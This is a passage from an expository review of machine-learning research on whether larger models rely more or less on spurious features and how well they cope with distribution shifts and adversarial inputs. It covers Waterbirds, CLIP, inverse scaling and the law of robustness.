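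Wald and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. Five existing methods for learning invariant classifiers clearly beat ordinary training when there were few dimensions, but lost that advantage as the number of dimensions rose and they began to interpolate. The two-stage method kept its accuracy. On Waterbirds, they added a penalty intended to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds. The penalty stopped working in ordinary training at about 1,000 random features, where the classifier began to interpolate. In the two-stage method, it reduced the difference in missed positives between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

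### Larger models under ordinary training

Reweighting needs group labels, which developers often don't have. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore examined ordinary training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), using several kinds of image network and BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify text. They varied depth and width separately, and compared pre-trained models with models that started from random parameters. Besides Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, they used MultiNLI, in which a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation such as "never", which appears much more often in the second sentence when it contradicts the first.

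Worst-group error did not rise with size in any of these settings. For models trained from scratch, it stayed about the same. Among pre-trained models, the larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, replacing a pre-trained 18-layer network with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

These results agree with what Sagawa and colleagues found for ordinary training. In their synthetic example, ordinary training favours the cue at every model size because relying on it gives 10% error, compared with 16% for the core features, so small models have no advantage over larger ones. Accuracy can still be poor even if it doesn't fall as models grow. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 39% on Waterbirds and 58% on CelebA. The smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 of the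 4,795 training images, so a classifier can fail on that group entirely with almost no effect on its average accuracy.

Where group labels are available, the training objective can matter more than model size. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the training loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and others found that it needs strong regularisation and fails in standard networks that can reach zero training error. They reported worst-group accuracies of 85% on Waterbirds, 88% on CelebA and 78% on MultiNLI, where ordinary training reached 67.5%. Pham and colleagues compared their own results with these figures, but the comparison is only approximate because the models and settings differed.

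Ordinary training can also make a model depend on a cue when it has memorised nothing. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied this effect in ridge regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. Suppose that the answer equals a core input, and that a spurious input has a correlation of 0.9 with it. With unlimited data and no penalty, regression gives the core input a coefficient of 1 and the spurious input a coefficient of 0. A penalty of 0.1 changes the coefficients to about 0.73 and 0.23, because the penalty applies to the sum of the squared coefficients, and splitting the weight between two similar inputs lowers that sum from 1 to 0.58. When the core input is 1, the correct answer is 1, but the prediction is 0.95 if the spurious input is also 1 and only 0.5 if it is −1.

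Bombari and Mondelli proved that the ridge penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases the model's dependence on the cue. A developer who tunes the penalty on data from the training source will therefore accept some dependence, because it improves predictions on that data. They also showed that an overparameterised random-feature model behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose effective strength depends on the degree of overparameterisation, so model size can affect the use of a cue in the same way as the penalty does.

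A strong penalty helps large reweighted models, which seems to contradict this result, but the two cases have different objectives. Reweighting makes errors on the minority count more in the loss, and the penalty keeps the model from reducing that loss by memorising. Ordinary regression gives errors on the minority no extra importance, so there the penalty mainly encourages the model to spread its weights over correlated inputs.

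### Class balance and pre-training

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of size also depends on whether the classes are balanced, and balancing them requires only the ordinary labels. They fine-tuned pre-trained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Three of their four datasets have unequal classes. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, CelebA has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, has a ratio of 7.9 to 1.

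When classes were balanced with an appropriate method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that interpolated and up to 40 among those that did not. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, most severely on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose much more with size than it had in the original experiments. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size, but the trend with size remained flat. A newer family of image models did improve with size on CelebA.

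The choice of balancing method matters because each affects the groups differently. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing examples from the smaller class more often, or giving them more weight in the loss, improved worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued it collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the few minority examples in the smaller class, such as blond men, because those examples came up so often.

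Discarding examples from the larger class avoids that problem, and it worked best on CelebA. It did harm on Waterbirds because one of the small groups, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class and lost two thirds of its images. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a mixture worked better, which first discards enough examples to bring the ratio between the classes down to 2 or 3 to 1, then shows the smaller class more often to correct the remaining imbalance. Worst-group accuracy reached 81% on Waterbirds and 78% on CivilComments.

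Pre-training may explain why size helps in these experiments but hurt in Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds test. In that test, the image features came from one fixed network, and the model grew by adding random combinations of those features. This gave the classifier more capacity to memorise but no better information about the bird. A larger pre-trained network may also supply less noisy core features, which would leave fewer exceptions to the core rule. In the synthetic example, halving the variance of the core noise would cut those exceptions from 476 to about 236, fewer than the cue's 300. Neither Pham's team nor LaBonte's tested this explanation directly. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the relative noise of core and misleading features may be favourable in Waterbirds and CelebA, where accuracy kept improving well after the models began to interpolate. On CivilComments, accuracy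 fell slightly after that point, and they could not explain the difference.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

All the classifiers so far learn p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input. Once such a model can classify most examples confidently from the background, its loss on them is close to zero and they teach it little more about the bird. A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead, the probability of an input given its label, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

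p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it can't stop learning once it has found a useful cue. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this approach with current generative models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to an image and chose the label that helped the model remove the noise most accurately. For text, they placed a token for the class before each comment and chose the class for which the model gave the comment the highest probability.

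They compared these models with ordinary training and with three methods intended to counter spurious features, and trained all the classifiers from scratch. Two of their five datasets involve a change of source. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and periods. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group or the new source:

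| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of the three other methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers also had the best in-distribution accuracy on three of the datasets, but on CivilComments their in-distribution accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. Part of the large gain on Waterbirds came from a pre-trained component that compresses the images. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 61.7%, which was still nearly twice that of ordinary training. Accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 93.8% with the same change.

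The generative classifiers' advantage does not come from their size. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary image network had 26 million, but enlarging the ordinary networks did not close the performance gap. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues also trained the two kinds of classifier with identical architectures and parameter counts. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% for the model that predicted labels from text and 61.4% for the generative one. Training the first model to also predict the text made no difference, so the model had to learn how the comments depend on the class, not just how to model the comments.

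Generative classifiers are still too slow for most uses, because the image version processes 100 noisy copies of each picture for every possible label. They also don't outperform other classifiers on all data. In a synthetic test with a reliable core feature, a linear generative classifier ignored the misleading cue after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. But when the researchers made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution.

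Adding parameters to the generative classifiers substantially improved accuracy on FMoW and CivilComments, both in and out of distribution. But on Camelyon17, a smaller model was much more accurate at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited training data.

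## Do larger models do better or worse when conditions change?

Among image classifiers trained on the same data, those that are more accurate on familiar images are usually also more accurate on unfamiliar ones, whatever their size. Adding parameters therefore tends to improve accuracy under new conditions whenever it improves accuracy under the old ones. It rarely closes the gap between the two accuracies, and more varied training data has narrowed that gap more. Results for language models are less consistent, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks.

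### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data from the training source with their accuracy on data from elsewhere. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. On a plot of one accuracy against the other, with both axes rescaled, the models trained on a given dataset fell close to a single straight line. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for:

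| Training data | New conditions | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

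Miller and colleagues varied the size, regularisation and optimiser settings of their CIFAR-10 models, and the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. If extra parameters made models fragile, the larger ones would have dropped below it. Longer training and more images from the same source also only moved models along the line. The pattern held on four other shifts, including fog and the satellite images.

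A model on the line still loses accuracy when conditions change, because the line lies below the points where the two accuracies are equal. A simple theoretical case shows how this loss can be both large and predictable. Suppose two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier draws a boundary between them. Its accuracy depends only on z, the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary in standard deviations of the noise. A z of 1 gives an accuracy of 84.1%, and a z of 2 gives 97.7%.

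Now let the shift multiply the distance between the centres by α and the noise by γ, and also push the centres in a random direction. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any boundary chosen beforehand, so the push has an effect of only about 1/√d. For every linear classifier, then:

new z ≈ (α / γ) × old z

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the classifier with 84.1% accuracy falls to 75.8%, and the one with 97.7% falls to 91.9%. Both lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same. The same conversion from accuracy to z straightens the lines in the experiments.

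The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the noise, and experiments by Miller and colleagues support this. R² was only 0.44 when they added random noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

The line also failed on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images whose test set comes from a new hospital. Models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Li and colleagues used this dataset when they found that a smaller generative classifier beat a larger one at the new hospital, so their result is weak evidence of a general size effect.

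Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can even have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with nuisance features that carry no information about the answer, can be enough to produce this negative correlation. They also proved that a linear classifier must have large out-of-distribution error under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. The danger resembles that of benign overfitting under covariate shift.

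### Separating robustness from accuracy

Because accurate models tend to do better everywhere, a high score on a shifted test does not show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

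effective robustness = shifted accuracy of f − β(standard accuracy of f)

In one of their examples, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. To complete the calculation, suppose that the shift halves the odds of a right answer for ordinary models. Model A's odds would fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, a predicted accuracy of 66.7%. Model B's would fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Subtracting these predictions from the actual shifted scores gives model A an effective robustness of +8.3 points and model B −5.8, although model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

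Enlarging a model can improve its accuracy under a shift even when its effective robustness is zero. Under the same baseline, a developer who raised standard accuracy from 80% to 90% by adding parameters would expect shifted accuracy to rise from 66.7% to 81.8%. Effective robustness would remain zero because the higher standard accuracy predicts exactly that gain. Someone choosing a model to use under the shift should therefore look at its shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is useful for judging whether a method improves robustness beyond making the model more accurate.

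Effective robustness can also be high for a model that has become less accurate under the new conditions. Taori and colleagues took models trained to withstand small changes designed to cause errors, tested them on sets of nearly identical neighbouring video frames, and scored each model on its worst frame in each set. The models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, even though this training had lowered their accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. Their effective robustness was high because their standard accuracy had fallen even further.

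Across 204 ImageNet models, architecture made little difference to effective robustness, which is accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts. The main exceptions to that prediction were models trained on far more data, and even their gains were small on the rebuilt ImageNet test. The largest gain among the examples given was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, and another, trained on 300 million images, lost 0.23. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because training on anything from half to a thirty-second of the ImageNet images changed accuracy but left effective robustness the same.

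The way a test is built can also create a misleading trend with model size. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by keeping only photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A series of increasingly large models would therefore seem to become robust suddenly, at a size that depends on which network was used to filter the photographs.

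### Why CLIP held up better

The largest exception is CLIP, a kind of image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns to match each picture from the web to its own caption. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck", without training on labelled examples. CLIP models lose about 6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

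Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness one at a time. They did not vary the number of parameters, since CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its robustness. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images and text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP.

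Fang and colleagues then took 15 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP training gives extra robustness, and trained a network on the pictures alone. They fine-tuned it on the images whose captions contained a class name, about 11% of the total, using those names as labels. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training, and had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts or using other training methods that compare pairs of images did not produce CLIP's robustness gains. They concluded that the gains came almost entirely from the more diverse set of training images.

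The web contains many sketches, so a model trained on web images may have seen something close to the images in a "new" test. LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a test made of sketches, compared with 0.04% for the ImageNet training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, then retrained CLIP. Its performance on the corresponding tests fell only slightly.

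A year later, some of the same researchers found a gap in this experiment. It had removed close matches to particular test images, but had left at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and graphics in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 images by hand and used most of them to build classifiers that separate natural images from such renditions. They trained the same CLIP network from scratch on several sets of about 57 million images each, and removed misplaced images from the tests as well:

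| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Every row had the same number of parameters and the same number of images, so neither can explain why accuracy on renditions more than doubled. The shortfall without renditions was also about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore comes from training on those styles. The training data still account for the gains, as Fang and colleagues concluded, but a test that counts as out-of-distribution for an ImageNet model may be close to in-distribution for a model trained on the web.

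The same confusion affects the measurement of effective robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on the Flickr collection. Each group looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from the other group's training source, because its accuracy on that test was lower and the baseline therefore predicted lower accuracy under changed conditions.

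One proposed measure of effective robustness predicts a model's accuracy under changed conditions from its accuracy on two standard tests together. When this measure was used to compare CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the apparent effective robustness of the ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The gains of CLIP models also shrank. Any claim that a large web-trained model is unusually robust for its accuracy therefore depends on which standard-test accuracy the comparison holds fixed.

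More varied training data can still help with a style that is missing from it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on natural images with different additions, keeping the network fixed and the size of the training set comparable. They then tested the models on sketches from one group of classes:

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the sketches |
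|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, such as clipart and paintings | 30.1% |
| The four styles, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The four styles, plus sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The four styles, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Accuracy is lower in the third row than in the second, even though the third-row models had seen sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, that a sketch always shows one of the classes they had seen as sketches. Replacing those sketches with ones of unrelated classes removed the shortcut, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. The models failed on very crude drawings from a timed game, even after training on all the other styles.

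They also found that ordinary classifiers became more robust as their training data became more varied, but that CLIP remained more robust. This differs from Fang and colleagues' finding that language adds no robustness of its own, so the training method may have some effect once the data are varied enough.

### When theory favours more parameters

The experiments with CLIP show that data can matter more than size, but they don't explain why a larger model would ever do better under a shift than its data alone would suggest. Some theory predicts that larger models will do worse. Older upper bounds on out-of-distribution error grow with a model's complexity, and Sagawa and colleagues proved that overparameterised classifiers can fail when a cue stops being predictive. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes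 a setting in which extra parameters instead reduce the error.

Let x be the input, g the true rule, ε the noise in the answer and δ the shift:

training: y = g(x) + ε

later use: y = g(x + δ) + ε

This is a covariate shift. Their example is a model that predicts men's weight from height, trained in one country and used in another where men are taller. The model they analyse uses m fixed random features, as Belkin and colleagues' digit classifier did, and combines them using the minimum-norm solution for the weights. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, as benign overfitting requires, and m is much larger than the number of training examples.

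As the training set grows, the excess error tends to zero on data from the same source but stays roughly constant under the shift. A shift about as large as the inputs themselves brings more of the noise stored in the weak directions into the model's predictions.

Adding random features then lowers the error under the shift. In a space with more dimensions, the patterns that store the noise of different examples overlap less, and a shifted input picks up less of that noise. Combining several models, each with its own random features, has a similar effect. Hao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why practitioners often report that larger networks and groups of networks do better under natural shifts.

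The result requires the shift to be independent of the input and the noise, and the rule g to stay the same. A shift that an attacker chooses for each input breaks the first condition. Sagawa and colleagues' birds on the wrong background fall outside the setting for a different reason: the link between the background and the answer changes. The two bodies of theory describe different shifts, so they don't contradict each other. Neither covers networks that learn their own features, as most large models do.

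### Language models and many kinds of shift

Results for language models do not fall on a single line like the one for CIFAR-10. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether models that needed fewer examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy were also more accurate out of distribution. They used 14 datasets across three language tasks, and they varied the models by enlarging them, adapting them to the task with a different method and pre-training them on more data. The relationship depended on the task and on how the models were changed. On some individual datasets, the models that needed more examples were more robust.

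Forecasts of a large model's performance are also less dependable out of distribution. Developers often train a series of small models and extrapolate to predict the loss of a large one. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) found that these predictions worked well for text like the training data but were less reliable for text from other sources. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer et al., 2023) reported mixed trends with model size when language models were fine-tuned to judge answers of one kind and tested on answers of another.

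A developer who sees a larger model succeed on one shifted test might expect it to succeed on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this expectation on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in the MultiNLI dataset. They fine-tuned models from three families on 128 examples from either MultiNLI (MNLI for short) or a similar dataset, SNLI, and tested them on seven others. HANS is a test designed to expose models that rely on superficial cues, and SciTail and PAWS are two of the other tests. These are some of the accuracies after fine-tuning on MNLI, averaged over three runs, where chance is 50%:

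| Model | Parameters | MNLI | SNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 81.6% | 72.7% | 65.8% | 51.7% | 46.3% |
| OPT | 30 billion | 89.0% | 86.8% | 74.7% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 | 7 billion | 75.1% | 67.1% | 55.0% | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| OLMo2 | 13 billion | 61.2% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| OLMo2 | 32 billion | 87.4% | 81.8% | 53.7% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
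| SmolLM | 3 billion | 93.7% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 63.4% | 68.7% |

Within the OPT family, the largest model did better than the smallest on every test in the table, though it stayed at chance on PAWS. In the OLMo2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 7-billion one on every test except SciTail. It also did worse on MNLI itself, so the fine-tuning may have worked less well for that model. SmolLM, a newer model with a tenth of the parameters of the largest OPT model, scored higher than it on four of the five datasets shown, but 22 points lower on SciTail. The scores are averages over runs that sometimes differed widely. On SNLI, the largest OLMo2 model's accuracy had a spread of about 25 points either way across its three runs.

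Better models tend to do better on most tests, so raw scores on different tests would tend to rise together. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed one model at a time through its fine-tuning. At each saved stage, they predicted the model's accuracy on a shifted test from its in-distribution accuracy, then subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy. This difference is again effective robustness, but measured across stages of one model's training instead of across models. They then calculated the correlation between these differences for each pair of tests.

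Suppose that at some stage a model's MNLI accuracy predicts 60% on SciTail and 55% on HANS, but the model scores 63% and 52%. The differences are +3 and −3 percentage points. If most stages look like this, the correlation between the differences is negative, and a higher score than predicted on SciTail tends to accompany a lower score than predicted on HANS.

The correlations were positive for some models and negative for others. Between SciTail and RTE, another of the seven tests, the correlation was −0.93 for the smallest OLMo2 model, −0.74 for the middle one and +0.61 for the largest. Between SNLI and SciTail, the same three models gave −0.87, +0.48 and −0.08. Across all the models, agreement between tests did not increase with size. SmolLM showed more consistent agreement than the smallest OPT model, an older model of similar size, so parameter count does not explain the difference.

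The study covers one task and very small fine-tuning sets, and correlations within a training run can't show whether the best model on one test is the best on another. Still, its results are a reason not to call a model robust after testing it on only one shifted dataset. Taori and colleagues found a similar problem in image models, where the correlation between effective robustness to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, and effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test was only 0.24.

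### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Mixed results leave open whether size can make a language model reliably worse, but *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) describes a possible case. The researchers gave models Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions, for example so that "len", which normally measures length, prints text, and "print" measures length. A correct continuation has to use the swapped names, but the models tended to prefer the usual ones. In some model families, they became more confident in the wrong answer as they grew.

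This is a small concept shift, because the same name now has to be used differently. A larger model has learned the normal use of "print" more thoroughly, which helps in almost every program but hurts in this one. The experiment used models from 2023 or earlier, so current models may not make the same mistake.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, set out to find more tasks of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning entries in *Inverse Scaling*. One of them asks a model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. Told to write a quotation ending in "heavy" and given "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models were more likely to continue with "fonder". McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

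- a preference for memorised text over the instructions
- imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data
- an easier task, hidden in the prompt, that distracts the model from the real one
- examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but on six it fell and then rose again. They suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, a medium-sized model does the distracting one, and a large model can recognise the distracting task and ignore it. Showing the model a worked example, or asking it to reason step by step, also improved performance. A downward trend over a limited range of sizes therefore doesn't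 reliably predict how a larger model will perform.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The newer models gave more correct answers, but they also often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have avoided the question. Suppose a small model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a larger one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy has doubled, but a user who trusts every answer would accept 35 errors instead of 20.

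Zhou and colleagues also found that the models made errors even on easy questions, where people can easily check the answers. No model was reliable enough at any level of difficulty to be used safely without supervision. The larger models did respond more consistently to different wordings of the same question. Many of them had also been fine-tuned on instructions or human feedback, which can itself make a model less likely to decline to answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The comparison covers only models released before the paper, and later training methods could change how often models decline to answer.

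How a user asks for an answer can also affect whether larger models do better. In a 2026 study, larger models did worse than smaller ones on some problems, but better when the researchers asked for brief answers. That instruction gave the models no new knowledge, so the larger ones must already have been able to solve at least some of the problems they had been getting wrong.

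## Does size protect a model against small or hostile changes to its input?

Unlike a new hospital or a new style of drawing, an attacker picks the change to a model's input that does the most damage. Size gives limited protection against this. In theory, a model needs very many parameters to fit noisy data while ensuring that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Larger image classifiers resist attacks better if developers train them to do so. Larger language models without such training have resisted attacks better on some tasks and worse on others.

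An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For small images, researchers often let each pixel change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, which people hardly notice. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, compare two error rates for a classifier f and a maximum change γ:

natural error = chance that f(x) is wrong

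adversarial error = chance that f(z) is wrong for some z within distance γ of x

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifiers of 2024 made close to zero errors on unaltered images but failed on almost 30% of images under attack.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a model's output can change. It is the smallest number for which, for every pair of inputs:

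|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

For the straight line fitted to the spring readings, L is about 10 millimetres per kilogram. The ninth-degree curve has a far larger L because it is so steep near the ends. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of its output, and the output for some image is 1. If L is 2, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.5 to change the answer. A small L therefore guarantees some protection everywhere. A model with a large L has no such guarantee, but it may still be hard to attack if the steep places are far from any real input.

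### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness has a price in parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples, each with d input numbers, and the answers contain noise of variance σ². If the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin ε, it must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant then satisfies:

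L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but at that size its L is at least about √d. Reducing L to a constant takes about nd parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. If ε/σ is also treated as a constant, the lower limit on L is about 28 with 60,000 parameters, 7 with a million and 1 with 47 million.

The proof works by counting. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function hardly varies. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, a function with an L of 1 typically stays within about 0.04 of its average. Such a function is very unlikely to match a list of random labels of 1 and −1. For any one function chosen in advance, the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent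 roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about:

e^(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The theorem also assumes noisy answers and parameters of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks whose parameters can be any size, while *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) extends it to two-layer networks without that limit. The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later bound that holds without it, for any data within a bounded region, but this bound is only of order n^(1/d). For MNIST that is about 1.01, which hardly constrains a model.

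Real images also vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. Most combinations of 784 pixels look like static, and handwritten digits are a much smaller set. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still applies if d is the number of ways the images vary, called their effective dimension. If that number is between 15 and 150, the law gives a requirement of 1 million to 10 million parameters on MNIST. In 2018 experiments that they cite, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The match is loose, partly because those experiments measured accuracy on new images, while the law concerns training error and smoothness.

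For ImageNet, they suggest that a robust model may need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the result depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which, with 14 million images, would require only 560 million parameters, a size robustly trained networks had already reached.

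### Enough parameters, but still not robust

A model can meet the law's requirement and still be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by constructing a model that stores the position and label of every training example, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. Its output equals the stored label at each training point and fades to zero within a distance of 1. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every new input is further than that from all the stored points, so the model outputs zero regardless of the correct label.

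Ordinary training may also fail to find a smooth solution. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two kinds of model that fit their training data exactly. The first combines fixed random features, as Belkin and colleagues' digit classifier did. For a wide class of these models, sensitivity to small input changes grows at least as fast as the sixth root of the number of training examples, however many parameters the model has. Multiplying the data by 64 doubles this lower limit on sensitivity.

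Their other model approximates a very wide two-layer network whose parameters barely move during training. If each unit responds identically to an input and its negative, the model's sensitivity is of order √(nd/p), so it becomes robust once p is well above nd. The law sets the same minimum size for both kinds of model, but only this kind becomes robust when it reaches that size.

Measurements on trained image networks fit a more favourable view of size. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) calculated upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant L for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both bounds followed the double-descent curve, peaking near the interpolation point. Beyond the peak, larger networks were therefore smoother, although a smoother network can still be easy to attack.

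### Weak points around wrong labels

Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law of robustness does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise in its data. There is good reason to stop early, because Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting even a few wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to small hostile changes across much of its input space while its accuracy on ordinary test data stays high.

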